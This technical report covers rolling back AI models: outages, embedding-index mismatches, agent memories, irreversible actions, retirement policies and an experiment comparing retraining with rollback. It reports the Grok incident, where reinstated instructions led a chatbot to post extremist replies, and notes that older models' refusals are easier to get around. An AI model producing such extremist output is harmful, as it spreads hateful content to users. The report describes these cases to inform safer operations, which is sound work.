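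A deployment can also destroy temporary data that a service needs to handle normal traffic. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an outage of nearly six hours on September 29, 2026, that affected Azure OpenAI and related services in Sweden. A routine deployment emptied the caches of an internal service at a busy time of day. A cache holds copies of recently used information, so the service had to request almost everything from another system. Together with two faults in how the service read its caches, this raised traffic to that system to about 20 times the normal level. The system's servers could no longer connect to their database. An automatic health check required a database connection, so it kept restarting the servers, and each restart left fewer of them to handle the traffic.

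The outage ended after engineers changed the health check so it stopped restarting the servers. They did not trace the extra traffic to the deployment until half an hour after the service recovered. An earlier rollback might not have helped, because the previous release would also have started with empty caches. A rollback would have removed the two faults if they were new, but Microsoft does not say when they appeared.

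### Two recoveries that worked

The day after the Swedish outage, Azure ended another outage by rolling back. Microsoft had paused operating-system updates for a group of network gateways, which connect customers' networks to its data centers. When the pause expired, many updates resumed at once, and the restarting gateways all requested their configurations. An earlier change had made each request slower to process, so the system supplying the configurations could not keep up.

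The trouble began at 20:30. Engineers paused the updates, moved traffic and tried to add capacity, which helped only temporarily. At 23:55 they connected the overload to the earlier change. They began to roll it back at 01:15, checked the result in one region and finished the others by 02:15, when the outage ended. They had spent almost three and a half hours finding the right change to reverse, much longer than the hour they took to roll it back.

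The rollback worked even though it removed only one of the two causes, the slower request processing that the change had introduced. Microsoft reports no stored data that the older software could not read. Anthropic's rollback of a server setting in September 2025 succeeded for a similar reason.

Saved configurations also worked this time. Some gateways had lost their connections because they could not fetch their configurations. After failing for about 30 minutes, they loaded the last good configuration from their own storage and reconnected. The saved copies were sound because the fault affected only the delivery of configurations. On Front Door, by contrast, the saved copy had come through the same process that produced the fault.

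Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, ended an outage in November 2025 by restoring an earlier version of a feature file, which lists the inputs for a machine-learning model. The earlier file still worked with the software around it. Returning to earlier inputs is harder when a system has since stored data that depend on the new ones, as happens with search indexes and the memories of AI agents.

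### Rehearsing the return

Operators can find many of these problems beforehand by practicing the rollback. Amazon's engineers install a new release on about half of the servers in a test environment, then on the rest, and then restore the old release in the same two steps. Each stage lasts long enough for every routine job to run at least once, while the test creates and reads records continuously.

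Tests can miss faults when the test environment is set up differently from production. In one case, Pokkunuri's colleagues had only one test server per service, so the old and new releases never ran at the same time and the test missed a fault that later appeared in production. In another case, they had several test servers but updated them all at once, which hid the same kind of problem. They now use the same deployment settings in both environments.

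The team behind DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, also rolls software back before every deployment and tests whether it still works. In a passage quoted by Willison (2022), the team warns that a rollback may not restore the state from before the upgrade, and that testers often miss the rollback procedure. Practice also saves time in an emergency. In about 30% of the Teams incidents, poor documentation, weak procedures or manual deployment steps delayed recovery even after engineers knew the cause. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* warns that emergency tools don't work if people never use them.

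Such tests can be fairly small. Every upgrade failure that Zhang and colleagues studied could occur with three servers or fewer, and close to 90% did not depend on precise timing. More than 80% appeared between consecutive major or minor versions. If rollback failures are similar, testing the two latest versions on a few servers would reveal most of them, but returning to a much older version needs a separate test.

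Shadow scoring covers only part of this for an AI model. It can reveal that the older version misreads today's records, but a version in shadow does not save anything that other programs use. A hospital should therefore also run the older version on a copy of the system, let it save everything it normally would, then restore the current version and check that it can read the results. Otherwise the hospital could roll back successfully, repair the newer version, and find that it can't return to it.

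## Parts of an AI system that do not return with the older model

A saved version of a model often leaves out parts of the system that the model needs, and engineers may have since adapted those parts to the newer model. Some mismatches stop the software with an error, but the more dangerous ones produce plausible but wrong answers.

| Part | What breaks | How the fault shows | What prevents it |
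|---|---|---|---|
| Input features | Values arrive in a new unit or with a new code for "missing" | Wrong risks, usually without an error | Save the preprocessing code with the weights |
| Tokenizer | The same token number stands for different text | Nonsense, or an error if a number is out of range | Save the tokenizer with the weights |
| Search index | Another model encoded the documents | Irrelevant search results, without an error | Label each index with its model and block mixed searches |
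| Decision threshold | The older scores have a different scale | Far too many or too few alerts | Save the threshold, then check it on today's cases |
| Instructions | The wording corrects habits of the newer model | Worse, shorter or oddly formatted answers | Test each set of instructions with each version |
| Caches | Stored answers come from the faulty version | The same complaints after the rollback | Store the version with every cached answer |
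| Add-on weights | They correct a different base model | An error if the sizes differ, otherwise worse answers | Record which base model they belong to |

### Parts that have to match the weights

A wrong threshold can look like an improvement. Suppose the hospital's current risk score uses an alert threshold of 30%, the older one used 12%, and each produced about 50 alerts a week. If the hospital restores the older weights but keeps the 30% threshold, the ward might get only eight alerts a week. Staff may welcome fewer alerts until somebody notices that the score is missing patients.

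A tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and numbers them, can cause problems even when it matches the weights. An older tokenizer may split the same text into 20% more tokens. A request of 7,000 tokens then becomes 8,400, and if the older model accepts only 8,192, the software may cut off the end without warning.

Add-on weights are a small set of numbers that an operator trains to adapt a large model to one task. In a common method, the adapted weights are W + BA, where W is a table of weights in the base model and BA is the learned correction. If the operator trained BA on version 2 and then rolls back to version 1, they can still add BA to the older weights as long as the tables are the same size, but nobody has trained BA to work with version 1.

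Instructions written for the newer model can also make the older one perform worse. The length limits that Anthropic wrote for Opus 4.7 made Opus 4.6 write worse code too. Request settings may be lost as well. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, models from Claude 4.7 onward reject any temperature other than the default, and the API version of October 21, 2026 removed the setting. Suppose a customer tested Opus 4.6 at temperature zero and deleted the setting to move to Opus 4.7. If the customer goes back without restoring it, Opus 4.6 runs at the default temperature and its answers vary more than they did in the tests. If the customer has also adopted the new API version, trying to restore the setting causes an error.

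Cached answers from the faulty version can prolong the harm after a rollback. If a shop answers 40% of customers' questions from a cache and keeps each answer for a day, up to 40% of its answers just after the rollback still come from the faulty version. Emptying the whole cache at once can overload the service, as in Azure's Swedish outage, so keeping a separate cache for each version is safer.

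*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes four checks before a new version of a robot's skill goes live: whether other software can still call it, whether existing rules still constrain it, whether its behavior has become unsafe, and whether the fallbacks still work. The same checks make sense when restoring an older version, because the current software may never have run with it.

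### A search index built by another model

A search index stores each document's embedding, a list of numbers called a vector, and the software looks for the vectors most similar to the question's. A common measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in the same position and adds the results. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

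Suppose two versions of the shop's embedding model place its pages as follows:

| Page | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Delivery | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |

When the same version produces the index and the question's vector, a question about refunds gets the same vector as the refund page. Its similarity is 1 with the refund page and 0 with the delivery page. But if the shop rolls back to version 1 and keeps the index that version 2 built, the question's vector is (0, 1). Its similarity is now 0 with the refund page and 1 with the delivery page, so the assistant receives the wrong page. The software raises no error because it can compare any two vectors of the same length.

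Real embedding models fail in the same way. In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained two face-recognition models independently and used the new one to search faces that the old one had encoded. The search identified 0.0% of people correctly, compared with 59.3% when the old model did both the encoding and the searching. In *When Embedding Models Meet*, Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) tested every pairing of seven text models on three search tasks and found that pairs of different models failed almost completely.

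A simple safeguard is to run a few questions with known answers every hour. The operator can also watch the similarity score of the best result. Two unrelated vectors of 768 numbers usually have a similarity between −0.07 and 0.07, so a mismatch may cause a sudden drop in that score.

The thorough repair is to re-encode every document with version 1. At 5,000 documents a second, 100 million documents take 20,000 seconds, or 5.6 hours. An operator who kept the old index needs to encode only documents added or changed since the upgrade, which takes less than seven minutes for 2 million documents. Storing the old vectors takes about 307 gigabytes, at 768 four-byte numbers per vector. The operator also has to remove from the old index any documents deleted since the upgrade, or restoring it will bring back withdrawn product pages and data that customers asked the shop to erase.

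The embedding model, which handles search, is usually separate from the model that writes the answers, so a shop that is unhappy with the answers can often restore the older writing model without changing the embedding model.

### Making embedding models compatible

Shen and colleagues designed backward-compatible training to avoid re-encoding after an upgrade. A face-recognition model in training has a part that produces the vector and a classifier that uses the vector to name the person. The method trains the new vectors with two classifiers, a new one that learns as usual and the old one, which stays fixed. Training minimizes

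L(new classifier, new vectors) + λ L(old classifier, new vectors),

where L measures classification errors and λ sets the weight of compatibility. The second term pushes each new vector toward a place where the old classifier already gives the right name.

| Model for the search | Model for the stored faces | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.3% |
| New, ordinary training | Old | 0.0% |
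| New, compatible training | Old | 67.2% |
| New, compatible training | New, compatible training | 73.9% |
| New, ordinary training | New, ordinary training | 76.9% |

Compatible training achieved 45% of the possible improvement without re-encoding, but lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points once all the faces had new vectors. It failed when the old model used a different type of classifier, and searching the old vectors with the new model then lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 45.5%.

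A rollback pairs the old model's queries with vectors stored by the new model. Compatible training should help with this pairing too, because the similarity between two vectors is the same in either order. Shen and colleagues may have tested this pairing on images of pedestrians, if they list the two models in their usual order. The mixed pair scored 45.0% with compatible training and 26.7% without it, compared with 42.9% for the old model alone.

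The operator has to choose this protection before training version 2. Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues argue in *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems* (2021) that it can significantly hinder the new model. They instead store extra information with each old vector to help convert it later, which suits upgrades. The method in *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (2022) suits rollbacks better because it learns a conversion from each new version back to the previous one, and these conversions can be chained to reach any earlier version.

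If nobody prepared for a rollback, the operator can still fit a conversion afterwards. In the shop example, a quarter turn clockwise changes the question's vector from (0, 1) to (1, 0), which matches the refund page again. Maystre and colleagues do the same with real models. They encode 10,000 documents with both models, giving vectors xᵢ and yᵢ, and find the rotation or reflection Q that minimizes

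Σᵢ ‖Qxᵢ − yᵢ‖².

They then apply Q to every query and prove that if the two models' similarities for the same pairs of documents typically differ by δ, the average remaining squared distance is at most √(2D) δ, where D is the number of dimensions in each vector. With D = 768, the limit is 39δ. Unrelated vectors of length 1 have a squared distance of about 2, so the guarantee is useful only if δ is below about 0.05. In practice, the distances were well below the limit.

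Measurements differ widely on how much search quality remains when a new model's queries are converted and sent to an old index. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) and *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both report recall, the share of the right documents that appear in the top ten results, as a percentage of the recall after full re-encoding.

| Study | Old and new model | Rotation | Best conversion tested |
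|---|---|---|---|
| Vejendla | MiniLM and MPNet (text) | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Vejendla | Smaller and larger CLIP (images) | 94% | 98% |
| Vejendla | GloVe and MPNet (text) | Below 72% | 72% |
| Zhao and colleagues | MiniLM and bge-base (text) | 47% | 64% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Smaller and larger Qwen3 (text) | 96% | 96% |

Part of the gap comes from how the studies defined a correct document. Vejendla counted the documents that the new model ranked closest, while Zhao and colleagues used relevance judgments. They also point out that a conversion can keep a high percentage of the new model's recall and still do worse than the old model. MiniLM, the old model in one pair, reached 94.7% of bge-base's recall on its own, so a conversion that kept 90% would be worse than not upgrading. Of the 15 pairs they tested, a conversion beat the old model only for the Qwen3 pair, by less than half a percentage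 point.

These figures are for upgrades. Maystre and colleagues also tested weaker query models on a stronger model's index, which is the situation after many rollbacks, although they call it less realistic. In those tests, a general linear conversion sometimes worked better than a rotation. An operator should probably use a conversion only until re-encoding is finished, and only if it gives better results than keeping version 2 for search.

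Zhao and colleagues also tested a gradual method. For a rollback, version 2 would search its own index and propose, say, 50 documents for each question. Version 1 would encode those it had not encoded yet and choose among them, while a background job encoded the rest. If the index has N documents and each question brings up K of them, the expected share that m questions force version 1 to encode is at most

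1 − (1 − K/N)ᵐ.

If each question retrieved 50 documents at random from a collection of 100 million, a million questions would reach 39% of the collection. The real share is lower because popular documents come up repeatedly. Re-encoding documents only when they are retrieved spreads the work out but does not reduce it. In the tests, encoding 50 documents took 31 to 187 milliseconds, a delay customers would notice.

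### Memories and unfinished tasks

An agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, can leave behind much more than an index. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists memories, unfinished tasks, permissions, passwords, promises to other people and conditions that trigger an action. A stored preference can silently determine the details of a purchase, and a procedure saved after one success can run again where it no longer fits. The paper's survey of 435 works found more research on collecting and retrieving this stored information than on repairing it, and the paper calls rollback the rarest capability.

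Suppose version 2 of the shop's assistant wrongly noted that a customer has 60 days to return goods. After a rollback, version 1 reads the note and repeats the mistake. Restoring last month's notes would remove the error, but it would also erase the customer's new address. As with the hospital's lactate records, the operator needs to know which version wrote each note, and also where the information came from.

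*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that restoring an agent's environment but not its notes can leave the notes out of date. If a note records that the agent has installed a program and the restored computer doesn't have it, the next step that needs the program fails.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's conversation and working files together at each step. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier step, and the system restores both and adds a short summary of the failed attempt. The system reads the steps before that point from a log instead of running them again. On 82 engineering tasks, agents using this method completed more than agents that carried on, started again or had each action checked for safety, both with GPT-5.4 and with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The system restores only files in the working folder, so it does not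 undo messages already sent to other services.

A rollback can also interrupt a task. If version 2 has ordered a payment and the operator switches versions before the confirmation arrives, version 1 has no record of whether the payment went through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated lost confirmations without a change of version. Two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong, but recovered in 46.7% of those cases when a confirmation was lost. Repeating the request caused a duplicate, such as a second charge, in 53.3% of all trials. Larger commercial models showed a similar gap between completing tasks and recovering.

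The usual protection against duplicate requests is an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving server ignore a second copy. In the three workflows whose servers supported such keys, the agents recovered without duplicates every time they could do the task normally. In five other workflows without protection, every repetition caused a duplicate. Sah and colleagues computed the key from the task and the contents of the request. After a rollback, the older model might word the same request differently and produce a new key, so the operator should store the original key with the unfinished task.

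### Actions outside the system

Operators can always cut an agent's conversation back to an earlier point, but they can only partly restore the outside world (*Revisable by Design*, 2026). *Task-State Governance* (2026) divides actions into three groups. Reversible actions, such as changing a draft, leave nothing behind once undone. Compensatable actions can be countered by a later action, as when a cancellation follows a mistaken notification. Irreversible actions include deleting an account's archives or completing a financial settlement. The paper warns against an undo button that hides these differences and proposes a preview that marks every effect the system cannot reverse.

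Compensation does not undo every effect of an action. A refund returns the money for a mistaken charge, but the customer may already have paid an overdraft fee. Compensation is also harder when several agents work at once. If one agent cancels an order for the last item in stock and another then sells that item, reversing the cancellation requires changing the second sale too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that such reversals may need coordination, and gives sending an email as an example of an action that cannot be reversed.

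An old database method called a saga can counter actions a system has already taken. It splits a long job into small steps and pairs each with a countering action. If the job fails, the system runs the countering actions for the completed steps. An agent could instead work out these actions when it needs them, but *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that language models can make up details, including the inputs for those actions. For instance, an agent might refund the wrong order. It is safer to record the countering action, with the order number, when the original action takes place. Irreversible actions can only be guarded against beforehand, for example by requiring a person to approve them.

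### Records that the faulty version left behind

Outputs of a faulty version can remain in training data, feedback records and people's decisions. Published measurements of how much usually remains are hard to find, but a simple calculation shows how the problem can grow. Suppose the shop's assistant promised too long a refund period for 10 days before a rollback, and the shop later trains a new version on 90 days of conversations. About 11% of the refund answers are wrong. If the shop uses only answers that customers rated "thumbs up", and customers gave that rating to 30% of the generous wrong answers but only 10% of the correct ones, the wrong share rises to

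(10 × 0.30) / (10 × 0.30 + 80 × 0.10) = 27%.

The new version could bring back the fault that the rollback removed. The shop should exclude both the answers and their ratings, which again requires a version label on each record. Deleting the original records may not be enough. Ding and colleagues warn that deleted information can survive in records derived from it. For example, a summary of a customer's past conversations could still contain the wrong promise.

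Restoring the older model does not undo decisions people made using the newer model's output, so the organization has to address those separately. If a shop's model made a promise that led customers to buy goods, the shop has to decide whether to honor it. A hospital that withdraws a faulty score should use the restored version to rescore everyone still on the ward, and have staff review patients they sent home because of a low score.

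### Safeguards that the older version lacks

Restoring an older model also removes safety improvements trained into the newer one. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, changes the model's weights, so any done since the older version is lost. Filters that check requests and answers are usually separate programs, so the operator can keep the current ones.

Suppose a filter stops 90% of dangerous requests, and the newer model refuses 95% of the rest while the older model refuses 80%. Of 10,000 dangerous requests, 1,000 pass the filter. The newer model answers 50 of them and the older one 200, so the rollback quadruples the number of dangerous answers even with the filter in place. If the rollback also removes the filter, the older model answers 2,000. People have also had longer to find and publish ways around the older model's refusals, so the operator should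 test it against current attacks before restoring it.

Old instructions can be as harmful as old weights. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting extremist replies. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that a code change on July 7 had brought deprecated instructions back into use. The Decoder reports that the instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, and that Grok copied the tone of posts on X even when they were extremist. The change was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

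This was an update, not a rollback, but restoring a complete old release could also bring back withdrawn instructions. According to Wccftech, xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". If so, restoring older weights would not have helped. The explanation comes only from xAI, and Musk had at first said that Grok was too compliant with users' prompts. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new instructions. Other operators can prevent the same problem by deleting withdrawn instructions from their saved releases, as Knight Capital could have deleted Power Peg.

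### When nobody can run the older version

Customers of a model provider can go back only while the provider still offers the older model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. Claude Opus 4.1, whose name includes a release date of August 5, 2025, was retired exactly a year later. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on November 30. A customer who switched to the recommended replacement, Sonnet 5.5, on the day of the announcement had two months to switch back, but one who waited until November 29 had a day. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own retirement dates, so a model that Anthropic has retired may still be available there.

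OpenAI's policy is similar. Its standard API stops accepting requests for a model after the model's shutdown date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises minimum notice periods unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement, so the older version could be retired sooner if it proves unsafe. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, according to a notice quoted in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

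A developer can preserve a model's weights without keeping the model available. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, calls more than other AI laboratories had done. Anthropic hopes to make past models public again at some point, but for now customers cannot use the preserved weights for a rollback. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retires models because public access is costly and complex to maintain.

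Operators who hold the weights, such as a hospital with its own scoring model or a shop with an open-weight model, don't depend on a provider's retirement dates. But the weights may need a software library that no longer works on current servers or has a known security hole. The operator should save the software environment with the weights, run the model in it every few months on a fixed set of records, and compare the predictions with saved ones. Engineers can then fix any mismatch before anyone needs the older version in an emergency.

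## Choosing between rollback, retraining and waiting

An operator who knows that a model has become worse, and roughly why, can choose among seven responses.

| Response | What favors it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back | A recent update caused the harm, and the older version does better on today's cases | It leaves every other cause in place |
| Recalibrate | The model still ranks cases well but gives the wrong probabilities | It cannot correct the weights |
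| Retrain | The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed for good, and enough recent labels exist | It is slow, and the new model may be worse |
| Hand cases to people | The operator can tell which cases the model handles badly | Staff have limited time |
| Switch off | The harm is severe, the cause is unknown, and people can manage without the model | The model's benefits stop too |
| Alert | The evidence is suggestive, but there are too few labels to act on | Staff spend attention on it while the harm continues |
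| Wait | The problem is small or will probably pass | The harm continues |

Alerting and waiting both leave the current model in service, but an alert gets somebody to check the model and should start closer monitoring, so the operator can act sooner if the problem is real.

### Harm over time

Some responses work within minutes and others take months. Suppose a faulty update to the hospital score has raised weekly harm from 10 units to 30. Rolling back to the older version would lower it to 15 with today's patients, and turning the score off would lower it to 25. Recalibration needs two weeks of outcome data and would lower it to 18. Retraining takes six weeks and would lower it to 10.

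| Response | Harm per week | One-off cost | Total, 12 weeks | Total, 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 30 | 0 | 360 | 780 |
| Switch off | 25 | 0 | 300 | 650 |
| Recalibrate | 30 for 2 weeks, then 18 | 5 | 245 | 497 |
| Retrain | 30 for 6 weeks, then 10 | 60 | 300 | 440 |
| Roll back | 15 | 10 | 190 | 400 |
| Roll back, then retrain | 15 for 6 weeks, then 10 | 70 | 220 | 360 |

Over 12 weeks, rolling back alone is best. Over 26 weeks, the hospital should also retrain while the older version is in service, because the new model saves 5 units a week from week 7, which offsets the units added by retraining by week 18. The ranking depends heavily on how well the older version performs today. If it caused 28 units a week instead of 15, rolling back alone would total 346 over 12 weeks, and recalibrating would be best. These totals also assume that the alarm is real. If that is in doubt,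 the operator should weight the totals by the probability that the alarm is real, as in the earlier break-even calculation.

Retraining pays if the errors it prevents before the next change outweigh its cost. One of the policies that Sadeghian and colleagues tested turns this into a rule. It retrains after an alarm only if

accuracy lost × cases expected before the next alarm ≥ cost of retraining,

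with the cost measured in wrong predictions. If accuracy has fallen by 5 points and the next alarm is likely to come after 4,000 cases, retraining could prevent 200 errors, so it is worth at most that much. The rule is optimistic because it assumes that the new model recovers all the lost accuracy.

### An automatic policy step by step

The main policy that Sadeghian and colleagues tested uses fixed rules to choose between retraining, alerting and rolling back. It retrains only if a drift detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the 2,700 cases in the post-change training window have labels, and accuracy has fallen by at least 5 points. If there is an alarm but either of the other conditions fails, the system sends an alert and keeps the current model.

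A retrained model then goes through the two-stage canary release described earlier. It gets a fifth of the cases until 300 of them have labels, then all the cases until 600 have labels. The rollback margin is a 3-point shortfall in accuracy.

To replace the older model for good, the new one also has to show some evidence of being better. The system counts the cases that only one of the two models got right and calculates

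z = (right only by the new model − right only by the older one) / √(sum of the two).

The new model stays in use only if z is at least 1. If only the new model is right on 40 cases and only the older model is right on 30, z is 1.20 and the new model stays. If those counts are 38 and 32, z is 0.72 and the older model replaces it.

The corruption check uses only the inputs, so it doesn't have to wait for labels. It flags a variable if its mean or variance is more than three standard deviations from normal, if too many of its values are missing, or if its value has stopped changing. Some variables naturally stay constant for long periods, so the system compares each one with its own longest constant run in clean data. The system rolls back the model only after several failed checks in a row. It also keeps corrupted cases out of the drift detector, where they could cause alarms long after the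 rollback.

The system can also compare the two models' answers, which requires no labels. If they disagree on most cases, it stops the trial only if the new model also gives every case the same answer while the older model's answers vary. Disagreement alone is not enough reason to roll back, because if the relation between inputs and outcomes has reversed, a correct new model will disagree with the outdated one almost every time.

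Without a further rule, the system could alternate between retraining and rollback. A broken feed raises the error rate, the system retrains on bad records, the trial fails, and the older model returns. The errors are still there, so the system retrains again. To break this cycle, the system may not retrain for a period after a rollback, called a hold. After a rollback for corruption, the hold lasts until 200 cases in a row are clean or 5,000 cases have passed. After a rollback for poor accuracy, it lasts 1,500 cases. After a minimum wait, the system can end this second hold early if accuracy falls by 15 points, enough labels are available and the inputs are clean. The 15-point threshold is three times the usual one, so the problem that led to the failed retraining does not immediately trigger another.

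The whole process takes a long time. With labels arriving 800 cases late, it needs the following number of cases:

| Stage | Calculation | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting labels for retraining | 800 + 70% of 2,700 | 2,690 |
| Canary with a fifth of the cases | 800 + 300 / 0.2 | 2,300 |
| Canary with all the cases | 800 + 600 | 1,400 |
| Total | | 6,390 |

A shop that grades 5,000 conversations a day would finish in little more than a day, but a ward that scores 100 patients a week would need 64 weeks. The ward could use smaller windows, but it would miss more differences. Even with 600 cases, it could reliably detect only differences of about 2 to 3 points or more. Detecting a 1-point difference takes between 1,700 and 6,800 cases, depending on how often the models disagree.

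### Results on 13 data streams

Sadeghian and colleagues tested the policy on eight public data streams and on five more they made by adding drift or corruption to some of the eight. The public streams cover electricity prices, forest types, flight delays, weather, poker hands and three sets of insect-sensor readings. Every policy used a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive.

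The full policy competed with doing nothing, sending alerts only, retraining every 2,700 cases, and retraining after every alarm, which is called plain retraining below. Another competitor added the canary and rollback to plain retraining and changed nothing else, and the last one used the cost rule above. The score for each policy was

correct predictions − ρ × (retrainings + 0.05 × alerts + 0.2 × rollbacks),

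where ρ is the cost of one retraining in wrong predictions.

The full policy did not beat its simpler alternatives on most streams, although the researchers had predicted that it would. When a retraining counted as much as one error, either plain retraining or scheduled retraining had the best average score on every stream, with a tie on the poker hands.

The table shows what the canary and rollback contributed at that cost. The first two columns of numbers give the change in score, and the last gives the range of ρ in which the full policy beat plain retraining, scheduled retraining and doing nothing. "Unclear" means the result varied between repeated runs.

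| Data stream | Canary and rollback added to plain retraining | Canary and rollback removed from the full policy | Retraining costs at which the full policy won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | −246 | +1,618 | Unclear |
| Forest types | −18,595 | +14,242 | 146 to 1,706 |
| Poker hands | 0 | 0 | None |
| Flight delays | −9,530 | +17,937 | None |
| Weather | +59 | +167 | None |
| Insects, sudden changes | −12,383 | +11,854 | Unclear |
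| Insects, gradual change | −8,471 | +14,934 | None |
| Insects, recurring changes | −29,635 | +5,528 | Unclear |
| Electricity with sudden drift added | −2,094 | +1,376 | 237 to 961 |
| Forest types with gradual drift added | −15,764 | +18,621 | 162 to 1,984 |
| Weather with recurring drift added | −254 | −286 | Unclear |
| Flight delays with obvious corruption added | −8,634 | +14,876 | Unclear |
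| Electricity with corruption, then drift | −3,006 | +1,620 | 41 to 1,013 |

Adding the canary and rollback to plain retraining lowered the score on 11 of the 13 streams, and removing them from the full policy raised it on 11. On the forest data, adding them reduced correct predictions by 18,595, or about 3 percentage points of accuracy, and the system rolled back 57 times per run.

The main reason is that the trial rejected many new models that would have helped. Suppose a new model is truly 1 percentage point more accurate than the old one, and on 10% of cases one model is right and the other is wrong. With 600 cases, the new model has only about a 40% chance of reaching a z of 1. Comparing the models more precisely would not fully solve this, because when the data keep changing, results on a few hundred cases may be a poor guide to the next 10,000.

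The trial also had little to protect against, since a retraining carried no larger a penalty than a single error. If plain retraining produced a bad model, another retraining after the next alarm could replace it with little added penalty.

On the poker hands, which have very little drift, the full policy correctly triggered no retraining or rollback. On the other data, it did better when there was enough time between changes for the whole process to finish. In the insect data with sudden changes, the changes were at least 25,497 cases apart, and the full policy beat plain retraining by 2,769 points. Where the changes kept recurring, it scored 19,094 points lower than plain retraining.

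### When retraining is expensive

The full policy retrains less often, so it gains on plain retraining as each retraining becomes more expensive. On the forest data, it made about 29,000 more errors than plain retraining, but saved the equivalent of about 200 retrainings. The two policies are therefore equal when one retraining costs

29,000 / 200 = 145 errors.

Scheduled retraining falls behind at almost the same point. Above about 1,700 errors per retraining, even the full policy's retrainings do more harm than good, and doing nothing is best.

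Whether real costs fall within these ranges depends on the application. If retraining and revalidating a hospital score costs €40,000 and an average error costs €100, ρ is 400, which is inside all four ranges. If a shop can retrain for €50 and an error costs it €10, ρ is 5 and plain retraining is better. The researchers originally planned to test only values of ρ between 0.1 and 5, far below any value at which the full policy won on a stream with a clear range.

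The policy with the cost rule was harder for the full policy to beat. When each retraining counted as 1 or 10 errors, the cost-rule policy did better on 10 of the 13 streams. The full policy led on five streams when a retraining counted as 100 errors, and still led on five at 1,000, where it clearly lost on seven. Some of the full policy's large wins at 1,000 came from a weakness in the cost rule, which almost stopped retraining on the forest data and let accuracy fall to 42.5%. An operator who knows how many errors a retraining is equivalent to may therefore gain more from a simple cost rule than from a canary, especially when that number is low.

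### Corrupted data

Sadeghian and colleagues included rollback mainly to deal with corruption, and they tested two forms of it on the flight data. The obvious form replaced each value with a random one. The input check caught 99.9% of these cases, so the canary was hardly needed. The subtle form, designed to get past the input check, changed the units in some records and removed some values. The check caught only 0.5% of these cases.

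With subtle corruption, the full policy rolled back after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs, because the model had poor accuracy or did worse than always guessing the most common outcome. But the policy got about 56% of its predictions right over the whole stream, compared with 61% for plain retraining, and it did worse in all 30 runs. Adding just the canary and rollback to plain retraining also lowered the score, by 7,764.

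The researchers give two reasons for the full policy's poor result. The policy trained each new model on about 1,900 to 2,300 labeled cases, while plain retraining used 2,700. The decision tree also performed poorly with a variable that had 6,585 categories. In the test with obvious corruption, replacing the tree with a simpler statistical model raised the full policy's accuracy from 54% to 58%, a gain about as large as the gap between the full policy and plain retraining in that test.

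A third reason may be that the corruption never ended. A model trained on corrupted records had at least learned from the kind of data it would keep receiving, while the older model had been trained on clean ones. Rollback is more likely to help when somebody repairs the feed soon afterwards, but this experiment did not test that.

### Fixed and cause-specific holds

A hold that prevents needless retraining can also block retraining that the model needs. Suppose a data feed fails, and the system rolls back the model and holds off retraining for a fixed 5,000 cases. Engineers repair the feed after 500 cases, but a new treatment then changes the relation between records and outcomes. The system can't adapt to that change until the hold ends.

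Sadeghian and colleagues first looked for this problem on the electricity stream in which drift follows corruption. Neither a fixed hold nor the cause-specific holds described above blocked adaptation in any of the 30 runs. An unrelated rollback had triggered the fixed hold about 4,000 cases before the corruption, so the hold expired before the drift began.

They then built a new stream to produce the problem, with 2,266 corrupted cases followed by 500 clean ones and then drift. In all 30 runs, the fixed hold was still in force when the drift began, whereas the cause-specific hold had ended 146 cases earlier because the inputs were clean again. Average accuracy over the stream was 67.0% with the cause-specific hold and 62.5% with the fixed one.

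The size of this difference depends on how the researchers arranged the stream. If the drift had begun 200 cases earlier, both holds would have blocked adaptation. The experiment still shows that a system can safely end a hold early when the reason for it has gone, which a fixed hold doesn't allow. After a rollback caused by bad data, the operator should therefore end the hold when the feed is repaired, with a time limit as a backup.

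### Limits of the experiments

These experiments are the most detailed published comparison of rollback with its alternatives, but they do not closely resemble either of the report's two running examples. All the models were simple classifiers for tabular data. When the researchers repeated five comparisons with a different simple model, the full policy lost to plain retraining on the stream with corruption and then drift, where it had previously won. The 30 runs on each stream differed only in which cases went to the canary, and 12 of the 13 streams came from five original datasets, so the experiments include fewer independent tests than runs.

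The score also weights all errors equally, so it does not give extra weight to avoiding a week with a dangerous model, which a hospital might value more than slightly higher average accuracy. But the canary did not reliably provide that protection. Compared with plain retraining, it reduced the worst fall in accuracy over any 500 cases on only six streams. A test that weights some errors more heavily than others could still favor the canary.

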